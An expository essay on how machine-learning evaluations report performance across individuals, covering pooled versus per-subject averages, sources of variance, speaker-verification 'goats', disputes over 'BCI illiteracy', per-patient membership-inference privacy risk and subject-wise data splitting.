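# Reporting how machine-learning performance varies from person to person

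## Subjects, test records and averages

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs that make predictions. Developers collect many examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the program, or model, until its answers come close to the right ones. To find out how the model does on new cases, developers fit it on some of the examples, the training set, and count its errors on the rest, the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a benchmark as little more than training models however one likes on the training set and ranking them on the test set.

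Test cases very often come from people, such as patients who supply recordings of their brain activity, speakers who supply voice clips, or customers who supply reviews. Developers usually publish one score for the whole test set, but the accuracy for any one person can be quite different, which readers may not realize. For example, a model that is 89% correct overall can still be wrong more often than right for one person in five. Whether anyone notices depends on how the evaluators calculated the average.

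### Two ways to average

A record is one test case, such as a review, a recording or a day of data from a wristband. A subject is the person whose data the model predicts on, and a subject may supply one record or thousands. Suppose there are m subjects, that subject i supplies nᵢ records, and that the model gets cᵢ of them right. The per-subject score is then

sᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ

Evaluators who want a single number can put all the records in one heap, which gives the pooled average:

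P = Σ cᵢ / Σ nᵢ = Σ nᵢsᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Or they can score each person and take the plain mean of the results, which gives the subject average:

S = (1/m) Σ sᵢ

In P a person with 400 records counts eight times as much as a person with 50. In S they count the same.

Take two models, A and B, and ten users.

| Users | Records each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heavy users | 400 | 95% | 80% |
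| 6 light users | 50 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 light users | 50 | 40% | 80% |

Model A gets 760 of the two heavy users' 800 records right (95%), 270 of the next six subjects' 300 (90%) and 40 of the last two subjects' 100 (40%). Its pooled average is 1,070 / 1,200, or 89.2%. Its subject average is (2 × 95 + 6 × 90 + 2 × 40) / 10, or 81%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
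| Pooled average | 89.2% | 80% | +9.2 |
| Subject average | 81% | 80% | +1 |
| Median user | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Worst-served user | 40% | 80% | −40 |

A is therefore well ahead, barely ahead or far behind depending on the row, even though the models are the same in each. The two averages can also rank the models differently. If A's two worst-served users got 30% instead of 40%, its subject average would be 79%, below B's, while its pooled average would still be above 88%. This is a problem because benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out, accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does.

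I think the right average depends on what the number is for. If future use looks like the test set, the pooled average estimates the chance that the next request goes well. A company that answers millions of requests may reasonably want to know that. The subject average estimates the performance that a new user, drawn at random from the same population, should expect.

The gap between them has an exact form. With n̄ for the mean number of records per subject,

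P − S = Cov(n, s) / n̄

where the covariance runs over subjects. Here it is 9.8 / 120, or 8.2 points. The two averages agree when record counts have no linear relation to scores, and they agree trivially for Model B, whose scores do not vary. They part when the people with more data are also the people the model serves better.

The same problem arises in cluster-randomised trials, where investigators assign whole hospitals or schools, rather than individual people, to a treatment. A cluster corresponds to a subject here, and a participant to a record. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023) distinguish a participant-average effect, which weights every participant equally, from a cluster-average effect, which weights every cluster equally. The two can differ when outcomes or treatment effects depend on the size of the cluster, a situation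 called informative cluster size. When the team re-analysed one published trial, the choice of target effect moved the odds ratio from as low as 1.38, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), to as high as 1.83, which was (p = 0.03). Part of that range comes from a separate choice, whether to compare treatments within each cluster or overall.

Real record counts can be far more uneven than those in the example. In *LEAF*, Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) assembled datasets for federated learning, a method of training on many people's devices without moving the data off them. Their Reddit dataset covers 1.66 million users, with a mean of 34 records each and a standard deviation of 63. In their Shakespeare dataset, where each speaking role represents a user, the mean is 3,743 and the standard deviation 6,212. They want evaluators to specify whether they weight devices equally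 or data points equally, since weighting data points equally favours power users.

The median can also hide poor results for some users. Model A's median would stay at 90% even if the scores of its two worst-served users fell to zero. In a dataset of tweets, Caldas and colleagues found that including users with as few as three tweets lowered median accuracy only slightly but lowered the 25th percentile sharply. Some of that drop is probably sampling noise, since a score based on a handful of tweets can vary widely by chance.

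Averages also don't show how concentrated the errors are. Two users with a twelfth of the records account for 60 of Model A's 130 errors. *FETA* (2022), a study of systems that recognise people by how they swipe a touchscreen, also notes that certain high-error users contribute a larger share of the mean error.

Researchers on seizure detection work with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. For this task, *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evaluators add up hits, misses and false alarms within each patient, compute that patient's scores, and then average over patients. It also calls for reporting every patient's results where possible. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a subject-averaged score of this type to compare 29 language models on seizure detection.

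Even with the weighting settled, the choice of summary can decide which algorithm ranks first. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran 28 algorithms on private recordings from 65 patients, with between 18 and 98 hours for each patient. Their main score was F1, which combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct. Sz Transformer had the highest mean F1 over patients, at 32%, but when they ranked the algorithms for each patient and averaged the ranks, HySEIZa v1 came first. The difference between the two was not statistically significant and the effect size was negligible, so the result does not show that either is better.

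Equal record counts remove the weighting problem but not the variation between people. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a model that predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmark datasets. The test set had 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers whose reviews were not used in training, so the pooled and subject averages are equal. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but the 10th-percentile accuracy, which nine in ten reviewers reached or exceeded, was 53.8%.

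### Four things called variance

Papers almost always report an average with a second number, as in "accuracy 90 ± 3". The second number is usually a standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean, but papers differ in which values they calculate it from, and at least four choices are in use.

| Spread between | What changes from score to score | What "90 ± 3" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The person | If the scores form a bell curve, about two people in three get 87% to 93% |
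| Occasions, for one subject | The day or session | One person's accuracy moves about 3 points from session to session |
| Training runs | Random choices made in training | Retraining moves the overall score about 3 points |
| Cross-validation folds | Which data train the model and which test it | A different division of the data moves the score about 3 points |

Only the top row concerns differences between people. Strictly, the between-subject variance is the variance of people's true scores, and the measured spread also includes sampling noise.

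Data vary both between people and between occasions. The teaching page *Mistake 16* uses the example of a smartwatch that recognises hand movements. People perform the same gesture at different speeds and with the wrist at different angles, and one person also varies from one attempt to the next, though presumably by less. Scores vary between occasions too. For one of its 90% users, Model A might classify 24 of 25 records correctly in March and 21 of 25 in April. The per-subject score of 90% averages the two months, which would have given 96% and 84% on their own.

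A model's results vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to its users. Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in the starting values and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed fixes those draws. Researchers therefore train the same model with several seeds and report the spread. *BrainPro* (2025), which presents a large EEG model, reports means and standard deviations over five seeds. *ZeroMAG* (2026) does the same and warns that such a standard deviation is neither a standard error nor a confidence interval. A small "±" across seeds doesn't show whether the model works about equally well for everyone, though a hurried reader could take it that way. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) treats the held-out participants as the units of inference and the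 seeds as repetitions within one model design, so running more seeds doesn't increase the number of participants.

Varying only the seed misses most of the uncertainty in the overall score. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of chance at a time in five learning tasks, with 200 repetitions for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting values generally caused less than half as much.

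Cross-validation is one way of varying the data. The evaluator cuts the dataset into parts, or folds, and lets each serve once as the test set while the rest train the model. What the spread over folds means depends on what is in them. With one person per fold, it is largely the spread between people. With twenty people per fold, each fold score is already an average, and a badly served person mostly vanishes into it. The fold scores are not independent either, because the same data keep coming back in different roles. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of a mean over K random splits as

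σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) τ

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between two splits. More splits shrink the σ² term and leave τ, so anyone who divides σ² by K and stops there will be too confident.

Results can vary by quite different amounts across seeds and across folds. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) reports the median and interquartile range of its cross-validation results for each seed. For one network, the medians for four of the seeds were between 82.2% and 85.4%, while the interquartile range for each of those seeds was between 7 and 18 percentage points.

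Figures in parentheses can have different meanings even within one column. The main results table of *WILDS* lists 53.8 (0.8) for the Amazon reviewers and 0.45 (0.06) for a model that estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images. The 0.8 measures variation between models retrained on the same division of the data, while the 0.06 measures variation across five folds with different test countries, some harder than others. Koh and colleagues explain this in an appendix and warn that variation across folds can make models look less stable than they are.

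Model A's result could correctly be reported in three very different ways. If five retrainings moved its pooled average by 0.3 points, a paper could report "89.2 ± 0.3". The standard deviation of its ten per-subject scores is 20.6 points, so another paper could report "81 ± 21" for the same model on the same test set. A third might divide that standard deviation by the square root of the number of users to get a standard error, which is the uncertainty of the mean, and report "81 ± 7". To tell these apart, readers need to know which source of variability the error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The author checklist reproduced in *BrainPro* includes both items.

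### Overall, by group, by subject

Evaluators can report scores at three levels. At the overall level, they report one number for everybody. This number is sometimes an average of averages. For example, the headline comparison in *ZeroMAG* gives equal weight to each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, rather than to each participant. At the group level, evaluators report separate scores for groups such as women and men, or younger and older patients, which is called disaggregated evaluation. At the subject level, they report each subject's score, or at least the distribution of those scores.

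Group scores sometimes reveal differences between users that the overall score hides, but not always. Suppose Model A's ten users are split into two groups of five, and both of the 40% users are in the same group as three of the 90% users. That group averages 70% and the other 92%, so the difference is obvious.

The same ten people could instead be divided so that each group has one user at 95%, three at 90% and one at 40%. Both groups would then average 81%, and both would have a pooled average of 89.2%. A report by group would show no disparity, even though the model fails six times in ten for one person in each group.

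Group scores show the failures that line up with recorded categories. A speech recogniser may perform poorly on stammered speech, or a seizure detector on an unusual type of seizure, and neither problem need be related to age or sex. Per-subject scores do not need such categories, but the dataset must identify who supplied each record and include enough records from each person for the score to be meaningful.

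## Why an average can mislead about individuals

The argument against relying on an average alone is short enough to write out in full:

1. People use performance scores to make decisions about particular people.
2. Performance differs from person to person, and the differences persist.
3. An average does not show how large those differences are.
4. Therefore, an average alone is not enough for those decisions.

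An average is a poor guide to individuals only if the differences between them persist, so that users for whom the system is less accurate today are likely to be the same ones tomorrow. Suppose instead that a system's accuracy for each user varied at random between 60% and 100% from day to day. The users' scores would look very unequal on any given day, but 80% would still be the best forecast for each user.

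### Decisions about one person

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns a user's brain signals into commands, such as letters on a screen, and some versions require surgery. Thompson (2018), in *Critiquing the Concept of BCI Illiteracy*, points out that people who cannot operate such a device well may abandon it. A patient considering surgery wants to know whether the device will work for them, which an average across users can't establish. Likewise, a voice-operated door lock's high average accuracy doesn't help an employee whom it keeps rejecting.

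Other decisions concern a whole population. A hospital may buy one seizure detector for all its patients, and a researcher may have to choose which of two algorithms to develop further. The first premise is true of many uses of scores but not all, so the conclusion applies only where the premise is true.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Much of the vocabulary for persistent differences comes from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a voice belongs to a particular person. A system can make an error by rejecting the true speaker (a miss) or accepting an impostor (a false alarm). In *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues analysed the 1998 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find out whether some speakers cause more of these errors than others.

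They write f(j, k) for the distribution of scores when speaker j talks and the system compares the voice with its stored model of speaker k. With no differences between speakers, this distribution would not depend on who j and k are. That gives a null hypothesis for each type of problem speaker:

| Type | Description | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The default type, for whom systems work normally | None |
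| Goats | Hard to recognise, so they cause many misses | f(k, k) is the same for every k |
| Lambs | Easy to imitate, so impostors pass as them | For j ≠ k, f(j, k) does not depend on k |
| Wolves | Good at passing as other people | For j ≠ k, f(j, k) does not depend on j |

The evaluation used telephone speech from 500 speakers, and 12 research sites submitted results. To exclude differences due to equipment or recording conditions, Doddington and colleagues kept only women's voices, 30-second test segments, one type of microphone and calls from a different phone number than the training calls. This left 535 trials, from 154 women, in which the speaker matched the model. The official evaluation had compared each segment with only ten models, too few to find lambs and wolves, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its system on every combination of segment and model, which gave 399,462 impostor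 trials. The findings come mainly from that system, though most sites used similar ones.

They applied three tests. The F-test compares the spread between speakers' mean scores with the spread within each speaker's scores. The Kruskal-Wallis test makes a similar comparison using ranks, so it does not require normally distributed data. The Durbin test also uses ranks, but on a grid of speakers against models, and it allows for the empty diagonal where each speaker would be tested against her own model. To test for goats, they used the 39 women with at least five test segments. For the Durbin test, they used the 219 women with suitable data both as speakers and as models. They rejected all three null hypotheses at the 0.01 level.

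They then counted errors and found that the 25% of speakers who were most goat-like accounted for 75% of the misses. This figure, for which the study is often remembered, is less reliable than the tests. The system was set to miss 1% of true speakers. If that rate held, the 535 trials would contain only about five misses, and "75%" could mean three or four of them. Doddington and colleagues also ranked the speakers by the same scores they used to count the errors, so some concentration of errors would have appeared by chance alone.

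The tests also don't show that goats are a distinct class of people. Doddington and colleagues think it more likely that speakers form a continuum, with everyone more or less goatish, lambish and wolfish. When they plotted the lamb data, they saw no separate group. The three traits also seem largely separate. Lambishness and wolfishness were only mildly correlated (about 0.26), and goatishness was correlated with neither. They add that part of the effect may come from the telephone rather than the speaker, since certain people may tend to use certain types of telephone. An engineer would want to know the cause before deciding whether to change the model or the phone.

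### The same users on two days

Studies of brain-computer interfaces provide better evidence on persistence because researchers have tested the same people on different days. In *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2019) recorded 54 healthy adults in two sessions, each with three kinds of interface. In the first, called motor imagery, the user imagines grasping with the left or right hand. The second is a speller that flashes letters and detects the brain's response to the one the user is looking at. In the third, the user looks at one of four targets that flicker at different rates.

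Lee and colleagues set a threshold for adequate control at 70% for motor imagery and 90% for the other two. They publish every user's score, so readers can count how many people who fell below the threshold in the first session did so again in the second.

| Interface | Mean accuracy | Threshold | Users below it in session 1 | Of those, below it again in session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 71.1% | 70% | 30 of 54 | 25 |
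| Flashing speller | 96.7% | 90% | 6 of 54 | 2 |
| Flickering targets | 95.1% | 90% | 7 of 54 | 2 |

For motor imagery, the differences between users clearly persist from one session to the next. The correlation between users' scores in the two sessions is about 0.78, and 21 of the 24 people who reached the threshold on the first day reached it again. Each session's score is based on 200 attempts, so chance should produce errors of about 3 points, much less than the standard deviation of about 16 points across users.

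For the other two interfaces, low scores mostly did not repeat. Many of the low scorers were close to the threshold, and one wrong letter in the speller lowers a score by nearly 3 points. One person's accuracy with the flickering targets rose from 37.5% to 93.5%, and their motor imagery accuracy rose from 45.2% to 77.3%, which suggests a bad first day. Another user scored 53% and then 44.5% with the flickering targets, while most people scored above 95%. Researchers could not have distinguished these two users from a single session.

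Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between inter- and intra-subject variability in EEG-based motor imagery brain-computer interface*, recorded eight people once each and two others ten times each. Accuracy varied about as much across one person's sessions as across people. Two people are too few to show how common this is, so Lee and colleagues' study of 54 users deserves more weight on whether differences between people persist. But the result suggests that a per-subject score from one day can be well off that person's usual level.

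### The dispute over "BCI illiteracy"

Many researchers call users who stay below an accuracy threshold "BCI illiterate", and commonly put their share at 15–30%. Thompson thinks the concept is a poor one. It depends on a threshold that researchers rarely justify, and a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many users fall below it. In one study, 6.7% of users fell below 60% accuracy, but 48.7% fell below 70%. One group justified a 70% threshold as necessary for acceptable communication by citing a paper that said only that accuracy below 60% might make communication too slow. Researchers have hardly ever asked users what accuracy they would accept.

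The numbers vary so much because most people score in the middle. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* (2026) cites a study of 99 participants in which 70% scored between 60% and 80%, and 20% scored higher. As with the goats, a cutoff on a continuous scale creates a group of people who differ little from those just across it.

Thompson also objects that the word locates the defect in the user. A person may do badly because the relevant brain cells lie in a fold that scalp electrodes cannot read, or because the instructions were bad, and the label does not distinguish the two. *Critiquing the Concept of BCI Illiteracy* has not settled the matter. *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs* (2026) takes the opposite view, stating that between 15% and 30% of new users cannot produce patterns that any decoder could tell apart, however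 much they train. *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* (2015) concedes that the term is pejorative and that one could equally blame the software, but keeps the term because it is established.

It is hard to see how anyone could show that no decoder would ever work for a person, and the data above fit better with a mismatch between a user and one particular system. In Lee and colleagues' data, accuracy in motor imagery was almost unrelated to accuracy with the speller (a correlation of −0.04) or with the flickering targets (0.06), so a low score in motor imagery is almost no help in predicting how someone will do with the other two. Scores on those two were somewhat correlated (0.34), perhaps because both depend on responses to something the user sees. Huang and colleagues, with only ten participants, also concluded that poor control did not come from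 an inability to produce the relevant brain signals. *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* (2026) allows for both explanations, but all seven patients tested passed 70%, one of them at the second attempt.

Lee and colleagues report that every user could control at least one of the three interfaces, but even this finding depends on the scoring. Their results table marks one person as failing all three. That person's motor imagery score averages 70.6% with cross-validation on the whole session, and 61% when the decoder is trained on the first half and tested on the second. These two scores are more informative than labelling the person literate or illiterate.

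### How much an average can conceal

An average of 71% fits a population in which everyone scores 71%, and it also fits one in which half score 50% and half score 92%. That is the whole case for the third premise, and as logic it is hard to dispute. But an average does put a limit on how bad things can be. If the subject average is S, the share of subjects who score t or less can be at most

(1 − S) / (1 − t)

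because each of those people uses up at least 1 − t of the available error. With a subject average of 99%, no more than 2% of people can have a score of 50% or lower. With an average of 71%, as many as 58% could. The premise therefore has the most force for mediocre averages. For very good ones it shrinks to a question about a small minority, which can still be a great many people if the system has a hundred million users.

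The formula works only for the subject average, and a pooled average permits much worse.

### Total benefit

A health service with a fixed budget might care about the total good a system does. The mean score measures that total if benefit rises in a straight line with accuracy. Let b(s) be the benefit to a user whose score is s, and let S be the mean score. The total benefit over m users is Σ b(sᵢ), which equals m × b(S) for every set of scores only when b is a straight line.

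For many uses, a system's usefulness is not proportional to its accuracy. A speller that gets half its letters wrong is not half as useful as a perfect one. If motor imagery is useful above Lee and colleagues' threshold of 70% and useless below it, someone who looked only at the mean of 71.1% would expect all 54 users to benefit, but only about 25 exceeded the threshold in each session.

*The ASME-speller* (2026) describes a speller that users operate by listening. Ten people used it, with a mean accuracy of 76%. Seven exceeded 70%, which earlier authors consider enough for effective communication. One person scored 0%, probably because of too much movement during the recording, and the other nine averaged about 84%. The mean of 76% is therefore far above that one person's score and about eight points below the average of the others.

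In other cases the objection is right. If a system sorts documents and every correct answer saves a minute, the mean over documents gives the total time saved, and a budget planner doesn't need the per-subject scores. But a particular customer can't tell from the total how much time the system will save them.

### Comparing algorithms

Another reply is that researchers mostly use scores to find the better of two algorithms, and the mean is enough for that. This is right if one algorithm is better for everybody. It also holds up well if the exceptions are just noise, as in an example from Lee and colleagues' data. Two of their motor-imagery decoders, FBCSP and BSSFO, had nearly the same mean in the first session, 68.8% and 67.9%, but differed by more than 15 points for three users. One user got 76% with FBCSP and 52% with BSSFO. In the second session, the gaps for these three users were 0,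 1 and 0 points, so the earlier gaps were not a good reason to give each person their own decoder. Choosing a decoder by the mean would have lost these users at most about 1 point in that session.

The mean is less reliable for comparing algorithms when they were tested on different people. Doddington and colleagues cite an analysis of the previous year's NIST data in which different random selections of speakers changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of nine at a fixed miss rate. Differences of that size could easily exceed the difference between two algorithms.

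A recent study of wearable devices seems, on first reading, to show that the better method depends on the person. *Adaptive data selection improves wearable prediction under low baseline performance* (Kargarandehkordi, 2026) used about 30 days of heart-rate, step and questionnaire data per participant to predict episodes of raised blood pressure. Each model could train on only part of the data, from 20% upwards. The study compared choosing that part at random with adaptive policies, which select stretches of data where the model's predictions are least certain, where its predicted risk is highest, or a mixture of both.

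The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adaptive selection improved AUROC for 12 of 15 participants with heart-rate data alone, for 11 of 15 with steps added, and for 10 of 15 with all the data. For the rest, it stayed the same or fell. F1, which depends on a fixed cut-off for raising an alarm, improved for only 7 of 18 participants with all the data.

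These counts are an upper bound, because Kargarandehkordi compared the best adaptive policy for each participant with a single random baseline. If three adaptive policies were no better than random selection and all four results differed only by luck, the best of the three would still beat the baseline for about 11 of 15 participants. The AUROC counts are close to what chance would give, so they can't show that adaptive selection helps most people.

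Participants with weak baselines also gained more (a correlation of −0.67), and Kargarandehkordi suggests using adaptive selection for them in particular. This may well be good advice, but the correlation makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The gain is the adaptive score minus the baseline, so anyone whose baseline was low by chance will appear to gain a lot. A second period of data from the same participants would show whether the same ones benefit again.

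### Differences that nobody can predict

Knowing how much performance varies between people may seem pointless if no one can tell in advance who will be badly served. Thompson confirms that there is no definitive way to screen individual patients for poor BCI performance, so this concern is real.

Often, however, people can try the system first. In Lee and colleagues' data, results from the first motor-imagery session correctly predicted, for 46 of the 54 users, whether they would reach 70% accuracy in the second. The phantom-limb researchers similarly gave each patient up to three attempts at a test before treatment. People can easily try a headset, but they can't try an implant before surgery, so the spread in performance still matters for implants. An implant that gives every user 80% accuracy has the same average as one that gives half its users 100% and the other half 60%, but a patient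 could reasonably accept surgery for one and refuse it for the other.

The case for relying on the average is strongest when differences between people do not last. If each person's score is close to a fresh random draw every day, trying the model on someone first will not help, and the average is the best forecast for each person. In other cases a person's own past can be a good guide, and a personal baseline that always guesses their usual value can be hard to beat.

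### A hard case: the privacy of people in the training data

So far a low score has meant that a system works badly for its user. The argument is harder, and probably more important, when the score measures an attacker's success. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a trained model to find out whether a particular person's data were in its training set. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful attack reveals that the person has cancer.

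*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with averages by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both average 50.05%, but B is practically useless, while A completely exposes one user in a thousand. If an attack does no worse than a coin flip on anyone, that is the largest share of fully exposed users that a 50.05% average can hide.

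An average can also make an attack look too strong. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be in the training set. The researchers recommend setting a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and counting how many training examples the attack identifies at that rate.

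This is still an average over members. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr. At a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, the attack in that experiment found 4% of members on average but could detect one particular record 99.9% of the time.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for such people in seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms and heart recordings. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training set of about 100 models and absent from about 100 others. They compared the models' confidence in the record between the two groups, and computed

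AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the confidence in each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model that trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that did not. A patient's risk is the highest value among their records, since one correct inference is enough to expose them.

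Across each dataset as a whole, the attacks did little better than guessing, but a small proportion of patients in every dataset were highly vulnerable. Their vulnerability cannot be an accident of one training run, because the measure covers 200 models. Larger models left more patients highly vulnerable. In a set of skin images, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model compared, but the share rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and finally 1 in 10 with progressively larger models. The largest model was also much better at diagnosis. Records from small groups of patients were often over-represented among the most vulnerable.

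The figures may be somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues show that when all the models draw their training data from the same limited pool, they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. This makes the variances in the formula too small and the AUC too large. Their simplest correction multiplies the quantity inside Φ by √(1 − r), where r is the fraction of the pool used to train each model. With r = 0.5, as in the medical study, a measured AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, but one of 0.999 would fall only to about 0.986. This correction overshot on one of their datasets, so the true AUC may lie between the measured and corrected values. Fewer patients would then be above a given line, but those with almost certain exposure would remain exposed.

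Jälkö and colleagues consider the average a sound measure of how much a training method leaks about people in general, but unsuitable for finding the worst case. Evaluators usually compute it by applying one threshold to all records together. This fixes the average rate of false accusations but lets the rate for individual records vary widely, and in the experiments by Jälkö and colleagues it overstated the average risk.

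A patient deciding whether to contribute data needs to know their own risk, but that risk is hard to predict. Patients can't work it out themselves, and working it out on the developer's side took 200 models per dataset. Knolle and colleagues nonetheless want privacy audits to report risk for each contributor. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning". Differential privacy can reduce the risk without anyone having to predict which patients are vulnerable. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. In the team's tests it lowered the risk, although at the strictest setting some patients with several records still exceeded the bound for a single record. Protecting those patients requires a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records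 together.

Being in the training data can also change how well a model works for someone. In a follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) again trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and compared the models' predictions for records those patients produced later. The average shift was small, but for some records the predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. Predictions shifted toward the patient's earlier state of health. When patients returned with a new illness, models that had trained on their old records were significantly more likely to miss it. When patients' health had not changed, the same models looked more accurate than they otherwise would, so the two effects can partly cancel in an overall score. Hospitals cannot easily exempt returning patients, because removing names to protect privacy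 also makes it hard to tell whose data went into the model.

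## Testing on new people and against personal baselines

Models trained on a patient's old records looked more accurate than they should have when the patient came back in unchanged health. Many ordinary evaluations accidentally inflate accuracy in a similar way. If one person's records are in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the person, without learning much about the illness it is supposed to detect. In studies that follow people over time, a model can also score well just by learning what is usual for each of them. Evaluators can rule out recognition by testing on new people. To check whether a model has learned more than people's usual values, they can compare its accuracy with that of simply guessing each person's usual value.

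### Three ways to split the records

Take a study of 40 people, half of them ill, with 50 records each.

- In a record-wise split, the evaluator shuffles all 2,000 records and sets aside, say, 200 for testing. A typical person then has about 45 records in the training set and 5 in the test set.
- In a subject-wise split, the evaluator shuffles the people and sets aside four of them with all their records. The model trains on the other 36. Ten rounds with different people test everyone once.
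- In leave-one-subject-out testing, the evaluator trains on 39 people, tests on the remaining one, and does this 40 times. It is a subject-wise split with the smallest possible test set.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the danger with four imaginary people who each walk at a constant speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, so speed is a poor guide to the disease. But if each person supplies ten records and the split is record-wise, a model can reach 100% accuracy by matching each test record to the same person's training records and copying the diagnosis. With a subject-wise split, Saeb and colleagues expect roughly 50%, since the model will misclassify the slow healthy person and the fast patient. With the same split,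 a model that copied the diagnosis of whoever walks at the most similar speed would get all four wrong, because everyone's nearest neighbours have the opposite diagnosis.

They also ran a simulation in which the true error was known. The value of feature n in record r from subject s was

y = aβₛ + b·uₛ,ₙ + c·vₛ,ᵣ,ₙ + d·εₙ

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a fixed value specific to each person, v changes from record to record, and ε is a small offset that everyone shares. The u, v and ε values are drawn at random from a bell curve. Saeb and colleagues fixed the disease effect (a = 0.5), varied b and c between 0 and 2, and simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 records each. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and compared the error under each split with the error on ten newly simulated people.

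The subject-wise error was close to the true one, while the record-wise error was far too low. With few people, a larger b sharply raised the subject-wise error but left the record-wise error almost unchanged, because strong personal peculiarities hide the disease but also make people easy to recognise. The difference between the two errors shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group, but it persisted at the larger sizes.

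A real example comes from a public dataset of 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up or down stairs. Each of the 10,299 records summarises 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers. With a record-wise split, the model misclassified about 2% of records, even with data from only two people. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% for two people. It fell to 9% for 30 people, and to about 7% when the model trained on 29 of them at a time.

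Everyone in that dataset did all six activities, so identifying a person would not reveal which activity they were doing. The model did better with the record-wise split because it had already learned how each test person moves. That advantage is legitimate for a phone that its owner has already trained, and the 2% figure is misleading only as a forecast for people the model has not seen.

### The dispute over subject-wise splitting

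The journal also published Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, in which two reviewers of the paper comment and Saeb's team replies. Little accepts that models can confuse identity with diagnosis, but denies that subject-wise splitting is always the cure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cross-validation estimates the error correctly if training and test records are independent draws from the same distribution.
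2. Health records often cluster by person, but clustering alone does not make the records depend on one another.
3. A random record-wise split of such data leaves both sets with the same distribution.
4. A subject-wise split puts whole clusters in the test set, so the distributions differ and the estimate is wrong.

Little's analysis of voice data from people with Parkinson's supports this. For the feature examined, every person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's, while successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated (average correlation 0.06).

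This reasoning is sound if future records will come from the same people. But a new patient brings a new cluster, so the mismatch that Little counts as a defect of subject-wise splitting will also occur in the clinic. Saeb and colleagues reply that, in a small study with a record-wise split, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

Varoquaux, the other reviewer, thinks the intended use should determine how the data are split. A diagnostic tool for new patients should be judged by its expected error averaged over people, so all of a person's records must go on the same side of the split. A tool that tracks a known patient should be judged by its expected error for that patient, so the patient's earlier records belong in the training set. Saeb and colleagues add that a random record-wise split is wrong even for tracking, because the model would use a patient's later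 records to predict earlier ones.

Some of Little's other objections are stronger. Leaving a person out can remove a pattern the model needed, so it underfits and looks worse than a model trained on more people would. Subject-wise splitting also doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease and still do well on people it wasn't trained on.

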